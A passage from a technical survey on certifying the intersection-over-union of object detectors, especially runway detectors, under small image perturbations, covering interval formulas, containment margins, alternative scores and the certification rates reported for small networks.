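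The denominator of 1280 combines the outer box's area with the inner box's overlap, and no single box has both. This is the dependency problem in the IoU formula. Rossetti (2026), in a blog post also titled *VerifIoU*, likewise says that the plain version is easy to implement but can give very conservative bounds.

Encoding the IoU calculation as extra network layers causes a similar problem. Elboher and colleagues take this approach, though they define the verification problem much as Cohen and colleagues do. According to Brückner and colleagues, the resulting bounds on maximum, minimum and division are loose.

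#### A misprint in the plain formula

The 2024 preprint of IBP IoU prints the two limits with plus signs in the denominators and with the limits on the shared area swapped:

s_min / (A + a_max + s_max)  and  s_max / (A + a_min + s_min).

These expressions cannot be right. If the detector returns exactly the ground-truth box and the intervals have no width, all the areas are equal and both give 1/3, although the IoU is 1. In the worked example they give 0.22 and 0.41, while every box in the interval set has an IoU of at least 0.72. The printed lower limit is still sound, but it cannot exceed 1/3. Cohen and colleagues certified boxes at t = 0.5 with the plain version, so their experiments must have used a different formula.

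Changing only the signs gives s_min / (A + a_max − s_max) as the lower limit. This limit is also sound, and it is tighter than the one from the interval rules. Enlarging a box never shrinks its union with the ground truth, so the largest union is that of the outer box, A + a_max − s_max. In the example this union is 1056, so the lower limit becomes 576/1056 = 0.55 and the detector passes at t = 0.5. An implementation of the "plain" method can therefore pass or fail the same box depending on how its programmer corrected the formula. The figure of 0.45 follows from the subtraction rule in Cohen and colleagues' table of interval operations.

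### Optimal_IoU: the exact range

The IoU is neither convex nor concave, but if three of the predicted box's coordinates are fixed, moving the fourth toward its ground-truth value never lowers the IoU. Optimal_IoU, the exact method of Cohen and colleagues, follows from this fact.

They establish it with partial derivatives, but it also has an elementary proof. Let the predicted box have width w and height h, and let its overlap with the ground truth have width o and height v. While the boxes overlap,

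IoU = ov / (A + wh − ov),  so  1/IoU = (A + wh) / (ov) − 1.

If the predicted box's right edge is already beyond the ground truth's right edge, moving it further out increases w and leaves o unchanged. The fraction therefore grows, and the IoU falls.

If the right edge is short of the ground truth's right edge and moves towards it by a distance d, then w and o both grow by d. The part of the fraction that changes goes from

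(A + wh) / o  to  (A + wh + dh) / (o + d).

Adding dh to the numerator and d to the denominator moves the fraction towards dh/d = h. The overlap is no wider than the box and A is positive, so A + wh is larger than oh and the fraction was larger than h before the change. The fraction therefore shrinks and the IoU rises. If the boxes do not overlap, the IoU is 0 and cannot fall. Mirroring the picture gives the same result for the left edge, and rotating it by 90 degrees gives the result for the top and bottom edges.

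Brückner and colleagues rederived the partial derivatives and corrected typos in the original. One of the original derivatives has the wrong sign, implying that the IoU falls as the left edge approaches its correct position from outside. The accompanying table correctly shows where the IoU rises and falls, but it lists the derivative as 0 at the peak, where a coordinate equals its ground-truth value. Brückner and colleagues mark that point as non-differentiable because the graph has a kink there.

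#### The highest IoU

Each coordinate has its best value at the ground truth, wherever the other three are. The verifier can therefore choose the best value for each coordinate separately:

- If the ground-truth value lies in the interval, choose it.
- If it lies below the interval, choose l_i.
- If it lies above the interval, choose u_i.

Clipping replaces each ground-truth coordinate with the nearest value in its predicted interval. The clipped box has the highest IoU in the set because, for any box that overlaps the ground truth, changing its coordinates to the clipped values one at a time never lowers the IoU. In the worked example, all four ground-truth coordinates lie in their intervals, so the highest IoU is 1.

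#### The lowest IoU

On any interval, a quantity that rises to a peak and then falls is lowest at one of the two ends. Starting from any box in the interval set, the verifier can move the left edge to whichever end of its interval gives the lower IoU, then do the same for the other edges. No move raises the IoU, and the result is a vertex of the interval set, a box with each of its four coordinates at an end of its interval. There are 2^4 = 16 vertices, so the lowest IoU over the set is the smallest of the vertices' 16 IoUs.

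In the worked example, symmetry reduces these to nine different values:

| | Top and bottom edges both inward | One inward, one outward | Both outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right edges both inward | 0.720 | 0.743 | 0.763 |
| One inward, one outward | 0.731 | 0.747 | 0.760 |
| Both outward | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.758 |

The lowest IoU is 576/800 = 0.72, for the inner box. At the threshold t = 0.5, Optimal_IoU certifies the detector, but Vanilla_IoU leaves it undecided because its lower bound is 0.45.

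For the minimum IoU, the verifier cannot fix each coordinate in advance as it does for the maximum, because the worst end for one edge can depend on the positions of the others. In the table, moving the sides inward lowers the IoU when the top and bottom edges are inward but raises it when they are outward. If a coordinate's ground-truth value lies outside its interval, however, the IoU only rises or only falls along that interval, so the end farther from the ground truth is always the worst.

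The preprint's formula takes the minimum over the set {lower limits, upper limits}, which a programmer could misread as just two boxes, one with all four coordinates at their lower limits and one with all four at their upper limits. In the example, both boxes are shifted diagonally and each has an IoU of 0.747. A verifier that checked only these two would report a minimum above the true one, so it would be unsound. The preprint's text, however, refers to the vertices of the domain, and Rossetti also describes the VerifIoU rule as a check of the vertices.

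If l2 ≤ u0, the left and right edges can meet, so the interval set contains a box with no width. Likewise, if l3 ≤ u1, it contains a box with no height. Cohen and colleagues assign such collapsed boxes an IoU of 0, so the lower limit is then 0. Otherwise, every combination of coordinates gives a proper box, and the argument about vertices applies.

#### How much uncertainty each version tolerates

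Suppose all four intervals are centred on the ground truth, each extends r pixels either way, and the ground-truth box measures W by H pixels. As long as r is less than half the shorter side, the inner box is always the worst vertex, and the exact lower limit is

(1 − 2r/W) · (1 − 2r/H).

For small r, this falls below 1 by roughly e = 2r(1/W + 1/H). Vanilla_IoU falls below 1 by about 3e, because the smaller overlap reduces the numerator by a fraction e and the denominator grows by about 2e. Half of that growth is because the predicted area may be larger, and half is because the overlap may be smaller. For the 40 by 20 box, the four formulas compare as follows.

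| Formula | IoU limits when r = 2 | Largest r that it can certify at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla_IoU as printed in the preprint | 0.22 to 0.41 (upper limit false) | none |
| Vanilla_IoU from the interval rules | 0.45 to 1 | 1.7 pixels |
| Printed formula with only the signs changed | 0.55 to 1 | 2.3 pixels |
| Optimal_IoU | 0.72 to 1 | 3.8 pixels |

The tolerance is proportional to the object's size. For a square box at t = 0.5, the exact version allows each edge to vary by up to about 15 per cent of the side, which is 1.5 pixels for a box 10 pixels across and 0.44 pixels for one 3 pixels across. A distant runway in a shrunken image therefore needs much tighter coordinate bounds than a close one. If its box is 3 pixels wide, an uncertainty of 1.5 pixels in each edge makes the lower limit on the IoU 0.

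Checking 16 boxes takes more computation than evaluating Vanilla_IoU once, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible compared with the time CROWN or CROWN-IBP takes to bound the network's outputs. There is little reason to use Vanilla_IoU in an incomplete verifier that calculates the IoU once per image.

### What "optimal" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that no sound method can improve on Optimal_IoU if it receives only the four intervals. A sound lower limit cannot be higher than the worst vertex's IoU, because that vertex is one of the boxes the method has to cover. Likewise, a sound upper limit cannot be lower than the IoU of the clipped box.

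"Optimal" therefore describes only the second calculation. If the verifier overestimates how far the coordinates can move, Optimal_IoU computes an exact answer for intervals that are too wide. Even the tightest possible intervals don't capture how the coordinates move together, which is why the sideways shift gave 0.4 instead of 0.54.

Linear relaxation can preserve some of these links. The width of the box, z2 − z0, is a linear function of the network's outputs, so a tool such as CROWN can bound it directly, just as it bounds a coordinate. For the sideways shift, ideal bounds would fix the width at exactly 10, and a search restricted to boxes of that width would return the correct minimum of 0.54. But Optimal_IoU cannot use a bound on the width, because its proof assumes that each coordinate can move through its whole interval while the others stay fixed.

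Ignoring the dependence between corners loosens the bound more in anchor-based detectors. SSD computes widths with an exponential, so its boxes always have positive width, but the corner intervals may still include boxes of zero width. Suppose the centre of a box lies between 28 and 32 and its width is between 4 and 6 pixels. The left edge can then be anywhere from 25 to 30 and the right edge anywhere from 30 to 35. Both intervals include 30, so they allow a box of zero width, and Optimal_IoU returns a lower bound of 0. If the ground truth runs from 27.5 to 32.5 and the vertical coordinates are correct, the lowest IoU for any centre and width in these ranges is 0.38. Brückner and colleagues avoid this loss by bounding the IoU over the anchor offsets instead of the corners.

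Keeping outputs linked can take a lot of computation. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies joint requirements for keypoint detectors, networks that locate individual points in an image, by pruning and then solving mixed-integer linear programs. Pruning made the programs about a thousand times smaller for non-overlapping occlusions of the image, but only about a hundred times smaller for overlapping ones. The method was slower than its baseline in the overlapping cases because the sets of possible outputs were larger and more complicated.

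### When the ground truth moves

Both versions of the IoU calculation, like box stability, keep the ground-truth box fixed. Rossetti points out that they are therefore incorrect for rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

When the object moves, measuring IoU against the original ground truth can understate or overstate a detector's accuracy. Suppose the camera shakes and a 10-pixel-wide runway box moves sideways by up to 3 pixels. If the detector follows it perfectly, the true IoU is always 1, but the IoU with the old ground truth can fall to 0.54, and the exact calculation on the coordinate intervals gives a lower bound of 0.4. A good detector may therefore fail to get a certificate. The more dangerous error occurs when a detector ignores the movement and keeps its box in the old place. It then gets a valid proof that its IoU with the old ground truth is always 1, even though its IoU with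 the real runway can fall to 0.54.

Rossetti proposes to certify the minimum of

IoU(b_pred(κ), b_gt(κ))

over all permitted values of κ, the parameters of the movement. Replacing each box by separate intervals would not work well. In the camera-shake example, both left edges would lie in [7, 13] and both right edges in [17, 23], with nothing to tie them together. The lowest IoU would be 4/16 = 0.25, for instance between a box from 7 to 17 and another from 13 to 23, even though the two boxes coincide on every real image. For a pure shift there is an easy remedy. Moving both boxes by the same amount does not change their IoU, so the verifier can subtract the shift from the predicted coordinates before it computes their intervals.

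Rotation is harder because a rotated rectangle no longer has sides parallel to the image edges. Rossetti suggests describing the object by a polygon with, say, 256 vertices. A polygon would fit a slender, slanted runway better than an upright box, but it would need a new bounding method, because the rule that each coordinate has a fixed best value depends on the ground truth being an upright rectangle. With labels like LARD's, a more modest alternative is to rotate the four labelled runway corners and draw a new upright box around them. The ground truth would still be an upright box, but its coordinates would depend on the angle.

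### When several candidates compete

The theorem at the start of this section applies to a detector that outputs a single box. If a network produces many candidates, a verifier could bound the coordinates of the one that ranks first on the original image and certify its IoU. But this proves box stability only if the same candidate ranks first on every image in the perturbation set. If a small change in brightness puts another candidate first, the detector returns that candidate's box, which the proof does not cover.

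The networks that Cohen and colleagues tested have only one candidate box, so the assumption holds automatically. SSD has thousands of candidates, so the assumption needs a separate proof.

Brückner and colleagues avoid the assumption by checking every candidate that could have the highest score. Their verifier computes an interval for each score and discards any candidate whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit. For example, suppose three candidates have scores in [0.5, 0.9], [0.7, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6]. The second always scores at least 0.7, so the third can never have the highest score, but either of the others could. The verifier bounds the IoU of both and takes the smaller lower limit. If the lower limits are 0.72 and 0.55, the detector is stable at t = 0.5. If they are 0.72 and 0.3, the result is unknown.

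This rule is sound but can keep candidates that never win. Suppose darkening an image lowers two scores by the same amount, from 0.9 to 0.7 and from 0.8 to 0.6. The intervals [0.7, 0.9] and [0.6, 0.8] overlap, so the rule keeps both candidates, although the first leads by 0.1 throughout. A verifier with linear bounds could instead prove that the difference between the two scores stays positive. This is the same condition as robustness for a classifier, with candidates in place of labels. For all 8,732 boxes of a standard SSD network, the verifier would have to bound 8,731 differences.

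Scores and positions are also linked. A candidate may have the highest score only on dark images and be badly placed only on bright ones, so it never causes a failure. Separate intervals for score and position don't capture this link, but splitting the brightness range can rule out both happening on the same image. Brückner and colleagues' verifier has an option to split immediately, without calculating any IoU, when too many candidates remain.

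## Theory: what an IoU above a threshold says about where the object is

If a verifier proves that the IoU is at least t for every image in a perturbation set, this guarantees a minimum overlap between the predicted box and the ground-truth box, but it doesn't show which edge is wrong or in which direction. A little algebra gives the largest error each edge can have.

### How far off an edge can be

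Suppose the ground-truth box has width w and the predicted box has the correct top and bottom edges, so only horizontal lengths affect the IoU.

- If the whole box sits s pixels to one side, the two boxes share a width of w − s and together cover w + s. The IoU is (w − s) / (w + s), which is at least t as long as s ≤ w(1 − t) / (1 + t).
- If one edge is d pixels too far in, the IoU is (w − d) / w, so d ≤ (1 − t)w.
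- If one edge is d pixels too far out, the IoU is w / (w + d), so d ≤ (1/t − 1)w.

The two limits on a single edge hold even if the other three edges are also wrong. Moving an edge to its correct position never lowers the IoU, so for a given error in one edge, the IoU is highest when the other three are correct. The same limits apply to the top and bottom edges, with height in place of width.

| Largest error | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 |
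|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box shifted sideways | 33% of the width | 18% | 5% |
| One edge too far in | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| One edge too far out | 100% | 43% | 11% |
| Runway missing at the near end (example below) | 545 m | 295 m | 90 m |

The last row translates the second into metres for one runway. It is 1,500 metres long, on flat ground, and starts 2,000 metres straight ahead of a level camera. A point on the ground at distance D appears below the horizon by an amount proportional to 1/D, so the box reaches from 1/3500 at the top to 1/2000 at the bottom. If the bottom edge is too high by 30 per cent of the box's height, it lies at

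1/2000 − 0.3 × (1/2000 − 1/3500) = 1/2295,

and the first 295 metres of runway fall outside the box. They include the landing threshold, which is the line that marks the start of the runway, and the stripes just beyond it. They also include almost everything up to the aiming point, which Ducoffe and colleagues place 300 metres past the landing threshold.

So even a demanding IoU requirement leaves room for serious errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests a runway detector at an IoU threshold of 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5 because a safety-critical application needs more accurate boxes. The paper calls this threshold "rather strict", but a box that misses those 295 metres would still pass.

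### Equal scores, unequal consequences

Two predicted boxes can have the same IoU even if only one of them contains the whole object. For example, a ground-truth box might be 40 pixels wide and 20 high. A predicted box whose bottom edge is 4 pixels too high measures 40 by 16 and has an IoU of 640/800 = 0.8. A predicted box whose bottom edge is 5 pixels too low measures 40 by 25 and has an IoU of 800/1000 = 0.8. For the runway in the example, the first box cuts off the landing threshold, both near corners and 188 metres of tarmac, while the second contains the whole runway and a strip of grass.

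The corner-finding network can ignore the grass but cannot recover the missing corners. The first box leaves only two corners visible, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) reports that the estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem for self-driving cars with two predicted boxes for a truck ahead. The boxes have the same IoU and the same distance error, but one places the truck too far away and leaves its near end uncovered, so a planner could treat occupied road as free.

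*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the requirement for runways without IoU. An acceptable box contains the whole runway with a margin of x pixels on each side, where x is still to be chosen. Four of these researchers also worked on IBP IoU, so the people who certify IoU know that the system needs containment.

### The margin that guarantees containment

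A box with an IoU below 1 may cut off part of the object, but a system can enlarge every predicted box before using it. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021), Cheng, Schuster and Burton defined a safe pedestrian detection as one whose box strictly contains the labelled box. In *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), Schuster, Seferis and colleagues then worked out how much a box with an IoU of at least t must be enlarged to guarantee that it contains the labelled box.

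Their proof starts from the rectangle that the two boxes share. Let it have width o and height v, and let the ground-truth box measure w by h. The union is at least as large as the ground-truth box, so the shared rectangle covers at least a fraction t of that box:

(o/w) · (v/h) ≥ t.

Neither ratio can exceed 1, so each must be at least t. Hence w ≤ o/t, and the ground-truth box extends beyond the shared rectangle by at most w − o ≤ (1/t − 1)o on either side. The predicted box is at least as wide as the shared rectangle, and the same argument applies to height. The predicted box therefore always covers the object once it is extended by (1/t − 1) times its width on the left and right, and by (1/t − 1) times its height at the top and bottom.

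No smaller factor works in every case. If the predicted box covers only the left half of the object, the IoU is 0.5 and the right side has to move out by a full predicted width. The system doesn't know which side is short, so it has to extend both. The new width is

k = 1 + 2(1/t − 1) = (2 − t)/t

times the old one, and the area grows by k².

Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with the enlargement that a small YOLOv5 detector's boxes actually needed to cover the widths of cars in driving-simulator images.

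| IoU at least | Margin on each side | Width factor k | Area factor | Largest width factor measured | Average measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 3.00 | 9.0 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.86 | 3.4 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.22 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The average box needed hardly any enlargement, far less than a factor of 3. But at t = 0.5, the worst box needed a factor about ten standard deviations above the average. Enlarging it by the average plus six standard deviations, a factor of 1.78, would have left part of the car uncovered.

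Schuster and colleagues assume that the IoU never falls below t. Testing cannot establish this, but a proof of box stability can, though only for images in the perturbation sets it covers.

At t = 0.5, the enlarged box may be too large to be useful. Even if the original prediction was perfect, the enlarged box has an IoU of 1/9 with the ground truth, and the runway spans only a third of the crop in each direction. Zouzou and colleagues warn that the crop must also be small enough to avoid interpolation errors when the next stage locates the corners.

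Less enlargement is needed if the motion planner already keeps its distance from obstacles. For a car, Schuster and colleagues allow an apparent width of up to 7.43 metres, the diagonal of the largest car under German law. At t = 0.5, a buffer of half a metre on each side lowers the enlargement factor only from 3 to 2.87. At t = 0.9, a buffer of 0.82 metres makes enlargement unnecessary.

The formula also works in reverse, and gives a reasoned way to choose the IoU requirement. If the later stages can tolerate a box k times as wide and high, the detector needs

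t = 2 / (1 + k).

An IoU threshold of 0.8 corresponds to k = 1.5, and the usual threshold of 0.5 corresponds to k = 3. Cohen and colleagues left open which threshold a landing system should require, and at what distance from the runway.

A verifier that already has an interval for each coordinate can skip the IoU. In the earlier example of a 40 by 20 box with every edge within 2 pixels of its correct place, the lowest IoU was 0.72. From that IoU alone, the formula gives a margin of 39 per cent, or 14 to 17 pixels on the left and right, whereas the intervals show that 2 pixels are enough. Containment is also easier to verify than IoU because it consists of four linear conditions, such as "the predicted left edge is never to the right of the true one".

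### Small boxes and single pixels

All these limits shrink with the object, as the earlier coordinate tolerances do. The ground-truth boxes in Cohen and colleagues' runway experiments range from 70 to 706 pixels, presumably in area. A box of 14 by 5 pixels would be at the bottom of that range. If every edge moves in by one pixel, the box shrinks to 12 by 3 pixels and the IoU is 36/70 = 0.51.

| Ground-truth box | Every edge 1 pixel in | Every edge 1 pixel out | Whole box 1 pixel up |
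|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 5 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 44 × 16 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 140 × 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

At t = 0.7, a vertical error of one pixel makes the smallest box fail but barely changes the IoU of the largest. A detector equally accurate in pixels at every distance would therefore lose its certificates at long range first. Cohen and colleagues found their network unstable far from the runway, and IoU itself may account for part of that instability.

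One argument for a relative measure is that a fixed t allows roughly the same error in metres across the runway throughout the approach, because a sideways error of a tenth of the box's width is a tenth of the runway's width at any distance. The drawback is that in pixels, which the camera and the network work with, t = 0.5 permits large errors close to the runway and almost none far away.

The boxes that Cappi and colleagues ask for can also fail an IoU threshold. With a margin of x = 2 pixels around the 14 by 5 runway, a perfectly placed box measures 18 by 9, and its IoU is 70/162 = 0.43.

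### Scores that favour coverage

One alternative is to divide the shared area by the area of the ground-truth box alone. *USC* (2022), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, introduces this ratio as intersection over ground truth (IoGT), on the grounds that IoU reflects coverage poorly. Zouzou and colleagues use the same ratio for runways and call it intersection over area. The ratio is 1 whenever the predicted box contains the object, and enlarging the predicted box never lowers it.

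IoGT, the fraction of the ground-truth box that the predicted box covers, does not penalise excess area, so a box around the entire image always scores 1. IoU does penalise it, so Zouzou and colleagues keep IoU and count a detection as robust only if its IoU is at least t and its IoGT is exactly 1. An IoU certificate also guarantees some coverage, because the union is never smaller than the ground-truth box and IoGT is therefore never smaller than IoU. A proof that the IoU is at least 0.9 also proves that the predicted box covers at least 90 per cent of the true one, though it does not identify which part may be missing.

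Real detectors can score very differently on the two criteria. Zouzou and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 model on LARD that reached an average precision of 96.88 per cent by the ordinary standard, but only 0.77 per cent when a detection also had to contain the whole ground-truth box. Full containment is hard to achieve for a detector trained to fit tightly. If each edge were equally likely to fall inside or outside the true one, independently of the others, only one box in sixteen would contain the object. Averaged over coverage requirements from 80 to 100 per cent, the model's score was 46.92, so many of the failing boxes missed only a small part of the ground-truth box.

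They then enlarged the boxes using conformal prediction, a statistical method that set the margins from past errors on a separate set of images. The enlarged boxes were meant to contain the runway at least 70 per cent of the time. With an average margin of about 9 pixels per side, they did so 77 per cent of the time. The stricter score rose from 0.77 to 56.86, while ordinary precision fell to 92.67. This method adds far less area than the ninefold enlargement for t = 0.5, but its guarantee is statistical and holds only if the images in flight resemble those used to set the margins.

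Another alternative counts some parts of the object more than others. *EC-IoU* (2024) gives more weight to the parts nearest the vehicle. In the version that Liao and colleagues use, a point on the object has weight

(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α.

The weights apply to the object's own area and to the part that the prediction covers. For example, we can model a truck as a line from 8 to 12 metres ahead and set α = 2. A prediction 1 metre too far away and one 1 metre too close both have an ordinary IoU of 0.6. With the weights, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.66.

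Liao and colleagues offer evidence that such scores matter for safety. In their earlier driving simulations, average precision had a correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate (ignoring the sign). The standard composite score of the nuScenes driving benchmark and the score from *USC*, which combines coverage with distance, each had a correlation of 0.81. Averaging the nuScenes and *USC* scores raised this to 0.93, so the safety score worked best as a supplement to the standard one.

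In a second, more direct test, Liao and colleagues added the weighted IoU to the training of SparseDrive, a network that turns camera images into a driving plan. Over ten training runs, the average collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, while the ordinary IoU fell slightly, from 43.97 to 43.51 per cent. But when they applied the same training to two stand-alone detectors, standard accuracy improved as well.

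*EPSM* (2025) criticizes IoU-based scores for ignoring an object's type and speed. That criticism, made about road traffic, doesn't apply to landing, because a runway detector looks for only one type of object, which doesn't move. The criticism about the near end does apply, because the runway's landing threshold and aiming point are at that end.

### What no IoU can show

Even an IoU of 1 determines only the bounding box, not the runway's four corners or its direction. Besides the polygon mentioned earlier, Rossetti's *VerifIoU* post suggests using rotated boxes and pixel-by-pixel outlines to describe the shape more closely.

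IoU also does not depend on the detector's confidence. Dario and colleagues discard every box with a confidence below 0.695, a cut-off calculated for their detector at an IoU requirement of 0.7. If a darker image lowers a box's confidence from 0.72 to 0.68, the system detects no runway, however well placed the box is. Box stability, as Cohen and colleagues define it, would still hold because it concerns the top-ranked box regardless of its confidence.

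An image without a runway has no ground-truth box, so there is no IoU to certify, but the detector can still raise a false alarm. Cappi and colleagues point out that a stretch of motorway has the shape and clear edges of a runway, and that the markings that distinguish them may be invisible from a distance. Dario and colleagues count an image as a failure if it contains even one false box, which is a stricter test than a proof about the best box.

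Finally, the ground-truth box can be wrong. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of runway corners and found that its positions were usually off by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings. They therefore measured the corners again, separately for each of their five image sources. To see how such an error affects IoU, suppose a runway is 45 metres wide, the camera sees it straight on, and its label is 5 metres too far to one side. A detector that finds the real runway perfectly then has an IoU of 40/50 = 0.8 with the label.

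The error in the label adds to the error that the certificate allows. The Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the prediction to the real runway's box is at most the distance from the prediction to the label plus the distance from the label to the real box. With a certificate at t = 0.5 and a label whose IoU with the real box is 0.8, this bound is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The proof guarantees only that the prediction's IoU with the real box is at least 0.3.

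## Experiments with fast bounds on small detectors

A verifier can certify a detector only if it keeps the four coordinate intervals narrow. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues measured how often certification succeeds for two small networks, one that locates handwritten digits and one that locates runways. They bounded the outputs with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, without splitting into cases, then computed the lowest IoU with both Vanilla_IoU (the plain formula) and Optimal_IoU (the exact one). The tightest combination certified 97 per cent of the runway boxes against white noise of about a tenth of a grey level, and 28 per cent against a fifth.

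### The networks and the images

| | Digits | Runways |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 40, from the MNIST training set | 40 synthetic LARD views of Reykjavík's domestic airport |
| Image size | 90 × 90 pixels, grey | 256 × 256 pixels, colour |
| Ground-truth box | always 28 × 28 pixels | 70 to 706 pixels, presumably in area |
| Convolutional layers | 2, each followed by pooling | 3 |
| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
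| Weights and biases | about 2 million | about 17 million |

Cohen and colleagues made the digit images by pasting each 28 × 28 MNIST picture at a random position on a black background. The ground-truth box follows the edges of the pasted picture, not the outline of the digit, so it is always the same size and the network only has to learn its position. Runway boxes vary in size because the aircraft's distance from the runway ranges from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles (about 600 metres to 2 kilometres).

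The runway network is simple, with only one output box, but its layer list implies about 17 million parameters, compared with 11.3 million for the SSD model that Brückner and colleagues verify. Nearly all of the runway network's parameters are in one fully connected layer, which links 131,072 values to 128 neurons.

### The size of the perturbations

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. Cohen and colleagues do not state the scale of their perturbations, but image networks usually take values from 0 to 1, where one level is 1/255, or about 0.004. On that scale, the largest white noise they tried, 0.002, is half a level. The largest brightness change for runways, 0.02, is about five levels, and the largest contrast change is 10 per cent. If the network took values from 0 to 255 instead, the noise and brightness changes would be 255 times smaller.

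The maximum contrast change in the paper's settings for digits looks like a misprint. The paper lists 11 values from 0 to 0.2, which would be 0.02 apart, but its results include changes of 0.001 and 0.0014. A maximum of 0.002 would fit both results.

Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level in some pixel, so a noise certificate for 0.0004, about a tenth of a level, covers no other 8-bit image at the network's own resolution. However, the network receives a shrunken image in which each pixel replaces about 99 pixels of the LARD original. If the resizing averages them, a one-level change in ten of the 99 moves the result by a tenth of a level, so the certificate does cover some real differences between camera images. It doesn't cover much sensor noise, because independent noise with a standard deviation of two levels would have a standard deviation of 0.2 levels after averaging,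 twice the certified radius.

### What each method certified

These tables show the 2024 preprint's results for certified box accuracy (CBA) at t = 0.5, as percentages. "Plain" and "exact" refer to the IoU formula. The contrast rows give the change in the brightest possible pixel, since darker pixels change less.

**Runways**

| Perturbation | Grey levels | IBP, either formula | CROWN-IBP, plain | CROWN-IBP, exact | CROWN, plain | CROWN, exact |
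|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 25.0 | 97.2 |
| Noise 0.0006 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 75.0 |
| Noise 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Brightness 0.004 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Brightness 0.006 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.9 | 86.1 |
| Brightness 0.008 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Contrast 0.01 | up to 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| Contrast 0.02 | up to 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.0 | 58.8 |
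| Contrast 0.03 | up to 7.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.4 | 38.1 |

**Digits**

| Perturbation | Grey levels | IBP, either formula | CROWN-IBP, plain | CROWN-IBP, exact | CROWN, plain | CROWN, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0 | 76.9 | 100 | 97.4 | 100 |
| Noise 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 35.9 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Noise 0.0006 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Brightness 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0 | 87.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
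| Brightness 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Brightness 0.001 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17.9 | 92.3 |
| Contrast 0.001 | up to 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 88.6 |
| Contrast 0.0014 | up to 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |

IBP never certified a box, and a rough estimate suggests how far it was from doing so. At each layer, an interval widens by a factor equal to the sum of the absolute weights going into a neuron. If the weights were still the typical size PyTorch gives them before training, that sum would be about √n/2 for a neuron with n inputs. Neurons in the runway network's six layers have 27, 288, 576, 131,072, 128 and 128 inputs, so the sums are about 2.6, 8.5, 12, 181, 5.7 and 5.7, and their product is about 1.5 million. Suppose the ReLUs halve the intervals after each of the first five layers. Noise of 0.0004 then becomes an uncertainty of about 19 in every coordinate. If the network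 outputs pixels, the tolerance is only about 3.3 for a 44 by 16 runway box, which is near the top of the size range. Training changes the weights, so the true uncertainty will differ, but it would have to be several times smaller for IBP to certify such a box.

CROWN-IBP did better on the digits, but it benefited little from the simple form of a brightness change. At a radius of 0.0004 with the exact formula, it certified about 35 per cent of the boxes against noise and about the same share against brightness, while CROWN certified 66.6 per cent against noise and 100 per cent against brightness. This is probably because CROWN-IBP takes its limits for the hidden layers from IBP, which does not retain the fact that a brightness change shifts all the pixels together. On the runways, where the network has many more inputs per neuron, CROWN-IBP certified no boxes against brightness or contrast.

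With CROWN, replacing the plain IoU formula with the exact one improved the results substantially. For the 40 by 20 box in the earlier example, the exact formula allowed 2.2 times as much uncertainty in the coordinates. The gain on the runway results was similar. Under white noise, the plain formula certified 25.0 per cent of boxes at a radius of 0.0004, while the exact formula certified 27.8 per cent at twice that radius. For brightness and contrast, the exact formula matched the plain formula's results at radii roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times as large.

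Cohen and colleagues also express this gain as a "false positive rate" of 2.6 to 80 per cent for the plain formula with CROWN. These figures match the smallest and largest nonzero gaps between the two CROWN columns. At a contrast change of 0.001, for example, the exact formula certified 88.6 per cent of the digit boxes and the plain one 8.6 per cent. The plain formula never certifies an unstable box, so a false positive here is a stable box that only the exact formula certifies.

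The experiments ran up to 20 cases at once on a 20-core Intel server with 64 GB of memory. Bounding the network took nearly all of the time.

### How many images the percentages count

With 40 images, every percentage should be a multiple of 2.5, but most of these are not. The runway results for noise and brightness fit 36 images, since 97.2 per cent is 35 of 36 and 27.8 per cent is 10 of 36. The digit results for noise and brightness fit 39 images, apart from the 35.0, which is probably a misprint for 35.9 (14 of 39). The digit results for contrast fit 35 images.

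A plausible explanation is that Cohen and colleagues left out images on which the network was wrong before any perturbation. The percentages would then describe only boxes that started above the threshold. If the four missing runway images counted as failures, the best noise result would fall from 97.2 to 87.5 per cent.

The contrast experiment for runways must have used more than the stated 40 images, rather than dropping some, because at least 97 are needed to produce all six nonzero percentages. The contrast rows are therefore not directly comparable with the noise and brightness rows above them, where one image accounts for 2.8 percentage points.

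### Along one approach

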